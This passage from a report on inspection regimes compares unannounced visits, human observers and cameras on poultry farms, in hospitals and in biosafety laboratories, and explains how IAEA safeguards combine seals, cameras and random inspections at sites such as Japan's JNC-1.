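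The published coefficients are 0.36 for retraining, 0.32 for recognition and 0.08 for random timing. They understate the gap between the effects of consequences and timing, because each coefficient compares an option with the average of its category rather than with the baseline option. The full difference between fixed and random timing is twice 0.0766, or about 0.15, which multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.17. The difference between no consequences and retraining is 1.08, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. The best scheme in the model combines random monthly visits by a safety committee member with email feedback and retraining, and reaches 75% compliance.

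These percentages describe stated choices in scenarios that Qin and colleagues acknowledge were hypothetical, and nobody observed whether the workers wore their gloves. A worker may have picked a scheme because it sounded pleasant, and someone who planned to break the rules had no reason to admit that random visits would stop him. The study is therefore of little use for judging deterrence. It does suggest that for careless workers, what follows a visit matters more than its timing. About two-thirds of the workers were also less willing to comply when the inspector was an external expert, which is a drawback for any outside verifier.

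### Brief acts and night work

An inspector can miss a violation even when her visit is a surprise, because she may arrive at the wrong time. In the detection model, random visits seldom coincided even with a three-day violation, and many lapses last only minutes. If a worker handles samples in used gloves for five minutes of an eight-hour day, an inspector who arrives at random and stays for fifteen minutes has about a 4% chance of being there for any of it. She could see a missing hazard label on the laboratory's freezer whenever she came.

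Counts from unannounced visits therefore overrepresent lasting faults relative to brief ones. In 2012, the most common faults at Kentucky's unannounced inspections were missing soap or towels, missing hazard labels and out-of-date door signs, all of which persist until someone fixes them. These were not necessarily the most common faults in the laboratories, or the most dangerous.

Unannounced visits during office hours also miss night work. Zou cites two studies, one of them on oil pollution at sea, in which emissions rose after sunset. The satellite in Zou's own study passes over at about 10:30 in the morning, so it could not have recorded such a rise. An inspectorate could send people at night, but someone would have to let them in, and few staff would be there to answer questions.

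### Records, interviews and tests

Some checks need cooperation from staff, and an inspector who arrives without warning may find that the supervisor is on leave or that nobody present can open the training records. At Kentucky, the unannounced visits avoided this problem by leaving out everything that required a conversation. Inspectors therefore could not learn from these visits whether staff understood the safety procedures. They learned that from interviews at announced visits.

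Such checks found biosafety shortcomings in the Chinese city of Lishui, where teams of three to five experts assessed 73 medical institutions and 128 of their laboratories in 2023 and 2024. According to *Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors* (2025), only 52% of the institutions met the requirements for biosafety labelling, and 66% met those for system documentation, the written rules and procedures of a laboratory. About 84% had an adequate risk assessment, and 82% met the standard for staff training. Of the laboratories, 86% passed on their eyewash stations and showers, and 89% passed on how they operated their biosafety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures in which staff handle infectious material.

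A visitor can notice a missing label from the doorway, but judging a risk assessment requires an expert to read it and compare it with the laboratory's work, and judging an eyewash station requires her to turn it on. The study did not compare visits with and without notice, but every laboratory had to complete a self-assessment and correct its faults by a deadline before the visits began. Experts then visited a random sample drawn by the provincial and municipal quality control centres. Nearly half of the institutions failed on labelling even though they had seen the criteria, so forewarning a facility evidently does not remove every fault.

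The assessments ran through the province's "online supervision system", which, according to the study, monitored laboratories in real time. In the study, the system handled self-assessments, the experts' reports and the corrections that followed, so the results are not evidence about video monitoring.

The Dutch study also supports keeping announced visits. Klerks and colleagues concluded that they are the best way to assess how a nursing home is organised and whether it has what it needs to provide good care, but found that unannounced inspections place less of a burden on the home. Ehlers and colleagues report complaints from Danish doctors that preparing for a visit takes time away from their patients.

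Some of that preparation is useful in itself, since a laboratory that updates its procedures for an inspection has better procedures afterwards. Restaurant inspections provide some evidence. Trucks cites two studies of health departments that already inspected restaurants without warning and then added announced inspections, and compliance with the health codes improved in both.

An inspectorate with limited staff has to decide which facilities get which kind of visit. In an unpublished study of child-care centres, which Trucks also cites, Richard Fiene proposed using unannounced visits where they find many more faults than announced ones, and sparing centres that do well at announced visits. Sparing those facilities is risky. In 2012, three-quarters of the Kentucky laboratories did well at their announced inspections, and most of them would have escaped the visits that found the faults.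 An inspectorate should make at least one unannounced visit to a facility before deciding that announced visits are enough, because it can't otherwise learn how far the two results differ.

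## How do cameras compare with human observers and audits?

The closest thing to a direct test of audits against cameras took place on 24 poultry farms in Québec. A team including Manon Racicot, a veterinary epidemiologist, and Jean-Pierre Vaillancourt, a professor at the University of Montreal, tested whether audits or visible cameras would make people follow the hygiene rules at barn entrances. To protect the birds from infection, people entering have to change boots, wash their hands and keep the clean side of the entrance separate from the contaminated side. Some farms also ask for coveralls. The team measured compliance with hidden cameras, which filmed 2,748 visits by 259 people.

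Bimonthly audits made no difference to compliance six months later. Visible cameras made people much more likely to change their boots and respect the clean area during the first two weeks. After six months, compliance had fallen, and the team could no longer distinguish it from compliance on the control farms.

### How large was the camera effect?

The team reported the effect as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event under two conditions. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a worker who changes boots three times out of four has odds of 3. With visible cameras, the odds ratio was 9.6 for changing boots and 14.5 for respecting the areas. This does not mean that people changed their boots 9.6 times as often, which would be impossible if half of them already did so.

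Slides by Vaillancourt, covering 883 visits to eight farms, give baseline rates of 52.5% for changing boots and 15% for respecting the areas. From there, an odds ratio of 9.6 would raise boot changing to about 91%, and one of 14.5 would raise respect for the areas to about 72%.

Both estimates are very uncertain. The interval for boots runs from 1.9 to 48.4, which corresponds to a rate of anywhere from 68% to 98%. For the areas it runs from 1.2 to 175.1, or from 17% to 97%. The cameras probably helped at first, but the trial provides little evidence of how much. The 2,748 visits are less informative than the same number of independent visits would be, because the same people came back repeatedly and tended to repeat the same mistakes. There were also only 24 farms to cover audits, cameras and controls, so a few unusually careful growers in one group could shift the result.

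Knisley, in *Biosecurity Fatigue*, reports simpler figures from a talk by Vaillancourt. About 25% of people failed to change their boots when they knew of a camera, compared with 55% when they assumed there was none. These figures give an odds ratio of about 3.7, which is well below 9.6 but inside the interval.

The design of the entrance mattered too. In Vaillancourt's slides, the odds ratio for respecting the areas on the way in was 9.1 when the barn had a physical barrier. This comes from comparing barns, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that installed barriers and measured the change. But a bench that people have to climb over is hard to ignore, and there is no obvious reason it would stop working once they are used to it.

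### Why did the audits fail?

Racicot's explanation in *Ticket to Ride* (Hein, 2013) is that everyone takes care during an audit and then tends to go back to old habits. Advance notice would hardly matter for a rule such as changing boots. A worker who sees an auditor at the barn door needs only a minute to comply, so even a surprise audit would show good behaviour. Unannounced visits worked better at the Kentucky laboratories because many of the faults there, such as missing labels, persisted after staff noticed an inspector.

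Auditors also see very little of what goes on. An auditor who came twice a month and stayed all day would see about one barn visit in fifteen. If she stayed for only an hour each time, she might see none.

Farm workers in Britain have described the same pattern themselves. Royden, Christley and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Biosecurity in the Control of Campylobacter*, interviewed 28 people on 16 farms that raise chickens for meat. Interviewees admitted that they ignored some protocols unless someone was visiting or auditing them. Some regarded the exercise as box-ticking and saw audits as a way to satisfy managers and limit further supervision. Interviews cannot show how common this was, but people rarely invent admissions that make them look bad, and most of the farms had been nominated for the study by a company that buys from them.

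An auditor who read the records to make up for her short visits would have learned little about who had been in the barns on the Québec farms because, according to Hein, almost 70% of visits were missing from the logbook. Some entries were illegible, and others named visitors whom neither the farmer nor the employees knew.

### An observer in the room

*Video Surveillance of Hand Hygiene* (Sharma, Khandelwal and Mishra, 2019) compares human observers with video at a hospital in Jaipur, India. The study measured how often staff cleaned their hands at the five moments that the World Health Organization lists, which include before and after touching a patient. Observers watched each area for 30 minutes at a time. Reviewers then scored video sessions of the same length, with no observer present. The hospital had told all doctors and staff about the video.

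The scores for doctors in intensive care were as follows.

| Month (2018) | Observer present | Video only | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 72% | 20% | 52 |
| April | 71% | 25% | 46 |
| May | 78% | 30% | 48 |
| June | 81% | 38% | 43 |
| July | 82% | 42% | 40 |
| August | 85% | 50% | 35 |

Nurses and housekeeping staff showed a similar gap. Across all groups, the March average was 67% with an observer and 20% on video.

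Some of the gap may be due to hand cleaning that the camera missed. If a doctor rubs gel into his hands behind a curtain or with his back to the lens, a reviewer may wrongly count a failure. The August figures limit how much of the gap this can explain. Suppose the true rate without an observer in August was no higher than the 85% that observers recorded. The reviewers recorded 50%, so they must have recognised at least 59% of the hand cleaning that took place. If they recognised the same share in March, when they recorded 20%, the true rate that month was at most 34%. That is 38 points below the observers' figure, so the camera's blind spots can account for at most 14 of the 52 points.

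This calculation assumes that the camera's view of hand cleaning did not improve over the six months. But staff saw the video results at monthly meetings, and some may have learned to clean their hands where the camera could see them. If so, the camera missed more in March than the calculation allows for.

The observer effect does not explain all of the remaining gap either. Observers may have watched at convenient times or given colleagues the benefit of the doubt. To separate these causes, the hospital could have filmed the observed sessions and scored them from the video as well. Any difference between the two scores for the same half hour would come from what each scorer could see and how they judged it. The remaining gap between these sessions and the video-only sessions would come largely from the observer's presence. Sharma and colleagues also report only percentages, not the number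 of occasions, so the margin of error is unknown.

Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain unless staff behaved differently in front of a person. They also knew about the video, which suggests that a colleague watching in person influenced them far more than the cameras did.

### Seven farms filmed around the clock

The Dutch institute Wageningen Bioveterinary Research filmed poultry farms for much longer. *Identification and Characterization of Biosecurity Breaches on Poultry Farms* (Elbers and Gonzales, 2025) covers seven farms that had had avian influenza in the previous three years. Cameras ran day and night for four to six weeks, with posters on the walls to tell people about them.

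Breaches were frequent on six of the farms. On average, people failed to change footwear properly in 32% of entries to the building, to clean their hands in 29%, and to change footwear properly at the second barrier, before the birds, in 28%. Failures involving coveralls were much less common, at 3%. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right gives a 34% chance of completing all four.

That last figure treats the steps as independent. If hurried people skip several steps at once, the share of entries without faults is higher than the multiplication gives, and could be as high as 68%. Elbers and Gonzales also lacked data on how likely each breach is to carry the virus inside, so their percentages measure compliance, not the risk of infection. The standards came from biosecurity handbooks and, according to Wageningen Bioveterinary Research's *Implementation of biosecurity measures on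 poultry farms needs to be improved* (2026), are not part of Dutch law.

To test for an observer effect, Elbers and Gonzales compared breaches in the first and last weeks of filming. They found no significant difference and took this as support for the validity of their method. But the two weeks would also look the same if the cameras had made people more careful throughout. In Québec the effect was present after two weeks and gone after six months, so the Dutch study's four to six weeks of filming may have been too short for it to wear off. The Dutch study also had no hidden cameras or period without cameras for comparison. If there was an observer effect, people on the farms ordinarily behaved worse than the footage showed.

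The farms that took part may also differ from other farms. Elbers and Gonzales approached 27 farms, and 20 declined. Some were not interested or expected the study to take too much time. Others objected to the cameras, did not want to show their breaches, or feared that researchers would bring in infection. A farmer with that last fear might be unusually careful, so not every refusal suggests poor biosecurity. But a verifier that needs consent to install cameras could easily end up filming the facilities with the least to hide.

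### Why the effect of a camera fades

People stop noticing a camera, but that may not be the only reason the effect in Québec faded. People there may also have learned that skipping the boot change in front of it had no consequences. In Jaipur, compliance rose over a similar period, and staff saw their results at monthly meetings. Sharma and colleagues credit these meetings for the improvement, but they had no comparison group and cannot rule out other causes. Scores with an observer present also rose.

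Other hospital studies suggest that feedback improves hand washing but has to continue. Racicot, Cardinal and colleagues (2022), in *Technologies monitoring and improving biosecurity compliance in barn anterooms*, cite one in which feedback raised hand washing before patient contact from 12% to 68%. Seven weeks after the feedback stopped, the rate had fallen to 55%. In another, a training programme raised the rate from 13% to 73%, but four years later it had dropped to 26%.

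Giving feedback from video requires a lot of viewing, since one camera running for five weeks records 840 hours of footage. Poultry World's *Immediate ‘beep’ if farm biosecurity is ignored* reports Racicot's view that cameras are impractical even where workers accept them, because a manager would have to watch so much footage. Her team therefore tried sensors that sound an alarm as soon as a breach occurs.

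On an egg farm, chips in people's shoes and a sensor on the hand-gel dispenser detected 81 occasions when someone failed to clean their hands. People corrected the lapse after the alarm in 26 of those cases. On a chicken farm, they did so in one of 15. A later version of the system seemed to do better on a turkey farm. A camera, which the team used to check the sensors, recorded 16 visits without farm boots in two weeks with the alarm off and five in two weeks with it on. But the two weeks with the alarm on ran from Christmas into January, and lighter traffic may explain part of the drop.

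The turkey farm also shows why the team still needed a camera. The sensors reported 68 boot violations during the month, but the camera recorded only 21. If the camera was right, at least two-thirds of the sensor reports were false. The sensors also missed people who entered together, and counted others as leaving when they were only walking between two rooms.

A verifier may even find it easier to detect violations once workers stop noticing the camera. The footage then shows behavior closer to their normal practice than what an auditor is likely to see.

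In Hein's *Promoting biosecurity compliance*, written more than a decade after the Québec trial, Vaillancourt sees little evidence that compliance on farms has improved.

### A second person or a camera?

After accusations that a laboratory worker may have had a part in the anthrax attacks of 2001, one proposal was a two-person rule for American Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The rule would allow work only while at least two people were inside the laboratory. The directors of all the major American BSL-4 laboratories met in 2008 to discuss it, and *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) argues for cameras instead.

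Much of the time, the rule would change nothing, because several people are already working near each other. But in the evenings, at weekends and whenever one person's task ran longer than everyone else's, somebody would have to enter the laboratory, or stay in it, only to satisfy the rule. The directors argued that a companion with nothing to do adds time pressure, stress and distraction, all of which make accidents more likely. They accepted that trainees need supervision and that some work is too dangerous to do alone, such as handling monkeys, climbing ladders or moving heavy objects.

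In their view, cameras would give better assurance at lower cost. All the BSL-4 laboratories already had remote-controlled cameras that could follow a person. Staff outside could watch the work and call for help in an emergency, and the laboratory could keep the footage indefinitely. Freezers that held dangerous pathogens usually recorded who opened them. Together, the freezer log and the video would show who had taken something out, and when.

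The argument is plausible for accidents, although the directors offer no figures on how often either arrangement had prevented or detected anything. They also had a reason to prefer cameras, because they would have had to find the staff for a two-person rule. Their claim that cameras give more security is harder to accept as a general rule. A second scientist can read the label on a tube and may realise that her colleague is not doing the experiment he had planned. Someone watching a screen outside may see only a person in a protective suit moving small tubes, and the freezer log does not record what he does with them afterwards.

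On the other hand, the second scientist is busy with her own work and may trust her colleague too much to watch him closely, or may even be helping him. A recording lets other people check the same events later, including people who have never met either scientist. But in the arrangement that LeDuc and colleagues describe, the laboratory's own security and programme staff monitor the cameras, so an outside authority that suspected the management would need its own access to the footage.

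The two measures also fail in different ways, so a laboratory could use both where the risk justifies it. For example, it could require a second person whenever someone opens a freezer of dangerous pathogens, and rely on cameras for routine bench work. A thief would then need a willing or inattentive colleague and a way to hide the theft from the camera.

### What footage adds and what it misses

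The farm studies show what an inspector would have trouble learning without video. Finding that people skip a step in 32% of entries requires counting all the entries, including those in which nothing went wrong. Video also preserves the order of events. The Dutch definition of a proper footwear change ruled out stepping onto the floor in socks between one pair and the next, so a visitor who met someone in clean boots inside the barn could not tell whether that person had changed properly.

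Cameras also record times and events that visitors rarely see. The Dutch farms had more breaches per movement in the afternoon than in the morning. When transporters collected eggs or delivered young birds, nobody on film changed or disinfected their footwear. In Britain, workers told Royden and colleagues that they were less careful when an alarm called them to a barn at night or when equipment broke down. If an inspector were there at night, the worker would probably remember to change or disinfect his boots.

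Inspectors can find other faults without cameras. One Dutch farm provided no clean footwear at the first barrier, so people had to walk on in their socks. Another had no barrier between the outside and its central corridor. An inspector could have spotted either problem in a few minutes.

Footage is also poor evidence of quality or contents. At one Dutch farm, someone sprayed the concrete outside the barn on the morning of a delivery. Elbers and Gonzales could see the spraying, but doubted whether the disinfection was strong enough and whether the floor had dried in time. Someone would have had to take a sample to find out. In a laboratory, a camera high on a wall may not even show the label on a vial legibly.

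Cameras also record only what is in the frame. At a farm with several buildings, the researchers filmed the entrance room of only one. The same farm stored home-grown wheat in open silos, where sparrows could leave droppings in the feed. The researchers learned about the sparrows only because they had put a separate wildlife camera near the silos. Verifiers have to suspect a problem before they know where to point a camera, and walking around the site is often the best way to spot possible problems.

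Footage also does not show why someone broke a rule. In the British interviews, workers gave their reasons. Some doubted that the measures kept out *Campylobacter*, the bacterium they were meant to stop, and others put the birds' welfare first when something broke down. On video alone, a worker who ran in to restart the ventilation would look much the same as one who could not be bothered to change. Only the second calls for discipline, and an inspector would have to talk to both to tell them apart.

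### From careless farmers to deliberate violators

Most of the people in these studies had little to gain from hiding their behaviour. They broke hygiene rules in front of cameras they knew about, usually out of habit or haste. The share of breaches the cameras recorded is therefore weak evidence of how many they would catch if someone were trying to stay out of the frame.

The fading effect may not carry over either. A farmer can forget a camera because he has no particular reason to think about it, but someone planning to steal a pathogen does. Cameras could therefore keep deterring or diverting the thief long after honest colleagues have stopped noticing them. None of the studies here tested this.

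The failure of the audits probably carries over to sensitive facilities. If people with nothing serious to hide behave well only while an auditor is present, someone with a secret will do the same more carefully.

There was some deliberate deception on the farms, mostly involving evidence that the inspected people produced themselves. Racicot told Hein about a visitor who wrote in the logbook that he had put on coveralls when he had not. A hidden camera exposed the lie. Interviewees told Royden and colleagues that a league table of *Campylobacter* results for some British farms encouraged some people to cheat by taking samples incorrectly so that the tests would come back negative. A camera might show someone taking a swab, but not whether it came from the right birds, so the verifier would have to take the sample herself.

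## How do nuclear inspectors combine visits and cameras?

Video of a steel canister does not show what is inside, so nuclear inspectors measure the material themselves. They then leave seals and cameras in place to detect any tampering before the next visit.

### One canister, from declaration to re-measurement

Canister 17 arrives at the storeroom in January, and the operator declares that it holds two kilograms of plutonium oxide. The state passes this declaration to the IAEA. The declaration doesn't prove what is in the canister, but it gives the inspector a figure to check her measurement against. Without it, she could measure two kilograms and have no way of knowing that there should be three.

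The inspector then measures the canister. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, so she can use a detector on the outside to estimate how much is in the canister without opening it. Inspectors call this non-destructive assay. If they need a more precise answer, they take a small sample for laboratory analysis, which destroys the sample.

No camera can take over this step, because even a complete film of workers filling the canister would show only a powder going in.

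Someone could swap the powder after the inspector measures it and leaves, so she seals the lid. Fournier reported in 2016 that the IAEA issued and checked about 16,000 of its metal seals a year. Staff compare these seals with their records at headquarters, so the inspector leaves the site before anyone knows whether a seal she has removed was intact and genuine. She can check another type, called COBRA, on site. Closing a COBRA seal cuts some strands of an optical cable at random, and light shining through the rest forms a pattern that she can photograph and compare with the original. The agency is now replacing the metal seals with a new type that inspectors can also check on site, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

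A seal on a canister's lid stays intact if a thief carries off the whole canister, but a camera can record the removal and when it happened. Without footage, an inspector who found the canister missing in June would know only that it had been removed at some time since the last inspection in January.

The pictures then have to reach a reviewer. *Containment and Surveillance* reports that the agency's cameras used film in the 1970s, and that some inspectors had to develop it in their hotel bathtubs. Today the recorder either keeps encrypted pictures for collection or sends them to the agency, which affects how often someone has to travel. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, a goal it restated in a letter to Iran (IAEA, 2025), and it has the same goal for separated plutonium. If the pictures of canister 17 stay in the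 storeroom, an inspector has to fetch them about once a month to meet that goal.

Reviewers compare the pictures with what the operator declared, because a theft caught on camera could go unnoticed if no one checked. If the operator reported moving canister 17 on one Tuesday in March, the pictures should show a movement on that Tuesday and none on other days. If a radiation detector at the door records a sudden rise, the picture from the same minute can show what caused it.

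Reviewing the pictures is tedious, because a camera that takes one every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year, nearly all of an undisturbed shelf. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised image-recognition software for this task at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says the software saves inspectors substantial time. The software's error rate matters at least as much, since a person may never look at a picture the software did not flag.

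An inspector who measured forty canisters in January can rely on those measurements when she returns in June if the camera record is unbroken. If the camera failed for one night but all forty canisters are present with good seals, she might remeasure only a few as a precaution. Without seals, the same failure would have put all forty in doubt. Using seals and cameras together therefore reduces how much inspectors must remeasure after a single failure.

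### When nobody can measure again

The last step is not always possible. Spent reactor fuel cools in a pond for around five years, during which inspectors can check it by the faint blue glow it gives off under water. The IAEA recently authorised a partly autonomous robot to do this, which also reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. Once the fuel has cooled, operators move much of it into thick-walled casks or silos for long-term storage, and nobody intends to open these for a yearly inventory.

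The IAEA therefore tries to monitor the fuel continuously during the move. Fournier describes a neutron detector that travels on the cask and can run on its battery for up to eight weeks. On arrival, a gamma-ray detector monitors the loading of the silo while a camera records the transfer. After that, the agency's knowledge of the fuel depends on measurements taken before or during the move and on the record kept since.

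A single faulty camera would be a serious problem at such a store, so the agency can apply "dual containment and surveillance". Two devices cover each route by which the fuel could leave, and they work on different principles so that one fault or one trick does not defeat both. This addresses the weakness in the detection model, where having two methods lost most of its benefit if a facility could defeat both at once. The agency approved such an arrangement for a dry store in Brazil in the year to June 2025. In Canada, inspectors have also begun to use lasers to scan the welds that close the casks. If someone cut a cask open and welded it shut again, the new weld would not match the stored scan.

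### The scale of the work

Inspectors could also preserve the January result, but only by staying in the storeroom. Guarding one door day and night takes 1,095 person-days a year. Doing the same at 1,400 camera positions, about as many as the IAEA has, would take some 1.5 million person-days, or more than 5,000 inspectors. The IAEA reports that its safeguards department had 862 staff and consultants in 2019. One inspector could replace several cameras in the same hall, so fewer inspectors would be needed, but still far more than the agency could provide.

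The table shows how much the agency uses each method. The 2025 figures come from a video the agency showed at a symposium in Vienna, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-field verifications | 2,953 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,425 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
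| Seals verified | 25,900 | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |

The number of cameras has hardly changed, but more of the data is now transmitted automatically. The IAEA reports that it monitored 140 facilities remotely in 2019 and 165 in 2023. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists wider use of remote monitoring among the priorities for which the agency is seeking money.

The visits in 2025 covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which summarises the agency's safeguards statement for that year. That is about two per location, but these "in-field verifications" include more than inspections. *Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic in Implementing Safeguards Activities in Japan* (Terasaki, 2021) divides those carried out in 2020 into 2,034 inspections, 661 visits to check that a facility matched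 its declared design, and 161 visits under the wider rights of access that many states have granted. If the mix was similar in 2025, the average location had about one and a half inspections that year, close to the 1.6 derived from Roberts's figures for the early 2010s.

### What the IAEA wanted from surprise

Inspectors who no longer have to collect pictures every month can visit at times the operator cannot predict. The IAEA was combining the two methods in the early 2000s. *Present Status and Future of International Safeguards*, an IAEA speech given in Tokyo, describes facilities that sent data remotely and received unannounced or short-notice inspections. This had reduced fieldwork in Switzerland and South Korea. But unattended equipment also created more office work, because staff had to review its recordings, and the agency did not yet know whether the equipment would become less reliable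 when left alone for long periods.

The agency now reports that its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments have an availability of more than 99.9%. It calculates this by dividing the number of system failures by the number of times it used a system, then subtracting the result from one. The figure suggests that breakdowns are rare, but it doesn't measure the hours of coverage lost, and it would not count as a failure a working camera whose view is blocked by a stack of crates.

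The agency's 2002 guideline on unannounced and short-notice inspections set three objectives, which Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues report in *The site approach*. The inspections were to help detect and deter the diversion of material or the misuse of a facility, give assurance that the agency's cooperation with national inspectorates was effective, and help the agency use its rights of short-notice access to other places. Unpredictability was not meant to reduce the checking of declared material.

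Under the guideline, the agency could justify reducing its routine checks on some types of material and facility once it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The reasoning is that a stolen fuel assembly is of little use to a state that has no hidden plant for extracting the plutonium. According to elbalad.news, the agency found that all nuclear material in 75 states had stayed in peaceful use in 2025. For another 63 states where it had the same wider access, it could conclude this only for declared material. Making visits unpredictable would not by itself justify fewer checks in those 63 states under the guideline.

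Under the guideline, unattended and remote monitoring would work alongside the random visits for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because these materials require high detection probabilities and quick detection. A plutonium site in Japan became a test of this combination.

### The JNC-1 site

Japan accounted for 13% of the IAEA's inspections in 2020 and almost 20% of its days in the field, according to Terasaki's figures. The JNC-1 site at Tokai was especially demanding to inspect. It had a plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel, another that turned the plutonium solution into powder, and others that made the powder into fuel. The IAEA began a three-year trial of a new approach there in 2008.

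Until then, inspectors had planned their work facility by facility. But two neighbouring plants at Tokai both held plutonium solution, the extraction plant in its product tanks and the conversion plant in its feed tanks. If inspectors visited one on Monday and the other on Thursday, an operator short of material in both could, in principle, have shown them the same solution twice.

The new approach divided the site into sectors, each containing all the places that hold one form of material, even when they belong to different plants. Unattended radiation detectors, cameras and seals cover nearly all the boundaries between sectors, and resident inspectors measure some of the transfers with instruments. Kikuchi and colleagues say this verifies 100% of the flows, except for small transfers between the two fuel plants, which only the random inspections cover. The data go to an IAEA office on the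 site and to its regional office in Tokyo.

The operators also declare their stocks and movements often, for example weekly or monthly, instead of waiting for the next inspection. An inspectorate can then calculate what each sector should contain. If a sector began with 100 kg of plutonium, and the boundary instruments recorded 12 kg entering and 9 kg leaving, it should now contain 103 kg. If someone has secretly removed 2 kg, only 101 kg remains, and the operator can either declare the true amount or claim that all 103 kg are present. The table gives the results of three checks in each case, assuming perfect measurements.

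| | Operator declares 101 kg | Operator declares 103 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stock minus declared stock | 2 kg missing | 0 |
| Declared stock minus the inspector's measurement | 0 | 2 kg missing |
| Expected stock minus the inspector's measurement | 2 kg missing | 2 kg missing |

The first check, which needs no visit, exposes an operator that admits the shortage but not one that declares the figure the inspectorate expects. Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that concealment might show up as a mismatch between the declaration and the inspectorate's own books. It would if the operator lied about the transfers, which the boundary instruments measure, but not if it lied only about the stock. Inspectors have to enter the sector and measure the stock to find that lie.

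Some powder sticks to equipment and every instrument has an error, so a 2 kg gap in a busy plant's material balance might have an innocent explanation. Frequent declarations let the inspectorate close the balance many times a year. Statistical tests can then detect a series of small losses that would look like ordinary error in a single yearly balance.

### Random visits and borrowed material

The IAEA planned an average of 30 to 36 random inspections a year at JNC-1. Its resident inspectors choose the time and the sector, and give about two hours' notice. The operator must then quickly hand over detailed figures for that sector, and the inspectors pick items at random to measure or sample.

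Two hours' notice gives an operator enough time to borrow a canister from another building to fill a gap. But if the canister crossed a boundary between sectors, instruments would record the movement at a suspicious time. Moving it within a sector would also be risky, because inspectors treat the whole sector as one stock, and the canister would leave a gap on the shelf it came from. The operator has also declared its figures before learning when the inspectors will visit or which sector they will choose. Otherwise, it could spend the two hours adjusting its books to match the shelves.

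Random visits alone would be too slow to detect a theft reliably within a month. At 33 inspections a year, the middle of the planned range, there is a 93% chance that inspectors visit some part of the site within 30 days of a theft. If each inspection covers one of six equally likely sectors, an assumption made for illustration, the chance that they visit the right sector in that time is only 36%. Kikuchi and colleagues, who give no calculation, also doubt that random inspections alone could meet the agency's goals at a large plutonium plant. Boundary instruments are therefore needed to detect a theft quickly, in addition to visits that verify that the stock inside is real.

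Inspectors also use visits to protect the instruments. At two later sites, JNC-2 and JNC-4, which include the Joyo and Monju fast reactors, they come at random with two hours' or two days' notice. Among other things, they check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring devices and that the operator's advance information about its work is complete and correct. An operator that has moved a detector or covered a lens therefore can't count on having until the next scheduled inspection to undo the change.

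At JNC-1, Japan's own inspectors spent about 30% fewer person-days on site than under the earlier approach. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the IAEA might save a similar share, since the two inspectorates work together, but they had no figures for the IAEA or for the other two sites. They took part in the scheme themselves, as staff of the site's operator, the national inspection organisation or the responsible ministry. They based their view that the checks became no weaker on how the scheme works, not on a trial in which someone tried to take material past it.

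The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because two national inspectors stand by for the visits that the IAEA triggers. If both did so every working day, their standby time would total about 500 days a year. By comparison, national inspectors spent 725 person-days at all of Japan's reprocessing facilities in 2020. The IAEA's definition of a person-day of inspection requires access to a facility, so waiting in an office might not count.

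The arrangement also depends on having inspectors close by, since the trip from Vienna to Tokai takes more than two hours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Japanese officials negotiated with operators to admit inspectors as an exception to a two-week quarantine, according to Terasaki. The quarantine would have given facilities advance warning of an inspection. Terasaki also credits the IAEA's Tokyo office with limiting the disruption from quarantine rules that kept changing.

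### Enrichment plants and commercial secrets

At JNC-1, inspectors could enter any sector, but the operators of uranium enrichment plants have a strong reason to keep them out of the most important rooms. These plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The design of a centrifuge is a valuable trade secret and could help another country make material for weapons.

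The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also lets a state request a special accounting area around any process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves the area while seeing less of what happens inside. The instruments at JNC-1 measure the flows between sectors in a similar way.

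Measuring the declared flows is not enough at a centrifuge plant. A plant that makes fuel for power reactors normally enriches uranium to 5% or less, but its operator could enrich it much further by rearranging the connections between centrifuges or feeding the product through them again. The operator could also bring in undeclared uranium. In the early 1980s, countries that owned or were developing centrifuges discussed this problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The project led to limited frequency unannounced access, which, according to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, is meant to detect diversion and undeclared higher enrichment while protecting sensitive information about the process.

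The visits are unannounced so that the operator has little time to undo a change to the pipework, and infrequent so that inspectors learn as little as possible about the secret machines. A camera inside the hall would avoid the long gaps between visits, but it would also record those machines every day of the year.

Inspectors can partly make up for not being present during a violation by looking for traces afterwards. Since 1996 the IAEA has taken environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface and analysing the dust for uranium particles. Particles of highly enriched uranium could remain in a centrifuge hall long after the operator had restored the original pipework. At a declared plant, however, inspectors can take these samples only where they already have access, so even a few visits to the hall are valuable.

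Newer instruments provide a continuous record that reveals much less about the centrifuges. The IAEA developed an online enrichment monitor in 2015 and first used it at Natanz in Iran in January 2016. Fournier explains that a gamma-ray detector measures the uranium-235 in a pipe that carries gas out of the centrifuges, while pressure and temperature sensors show the total amount of uranium gas. Together, these give the enrichment level, which the device can store or send to headquarters in real time. It measures only the gas in the pipes it is attached to, so an inspector still has to walk through the hall to check that no other pipe bypasses it.

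## What happened when inspectors or cameras were removed?

At Tokai, inspectors checked the instruments, and the instruments monitored the facility between visits. Iraq in 1997 and Iran from 2021 each withdrew part of a similar combination of inspections and instruments and left the rest running, which gives a rough test of what each part had contributed. But both governments acted during a political crisis, and the crisis may have changed what they did at their sites as well as what inspectors could see there.

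### Iraq: cameras without inspectors

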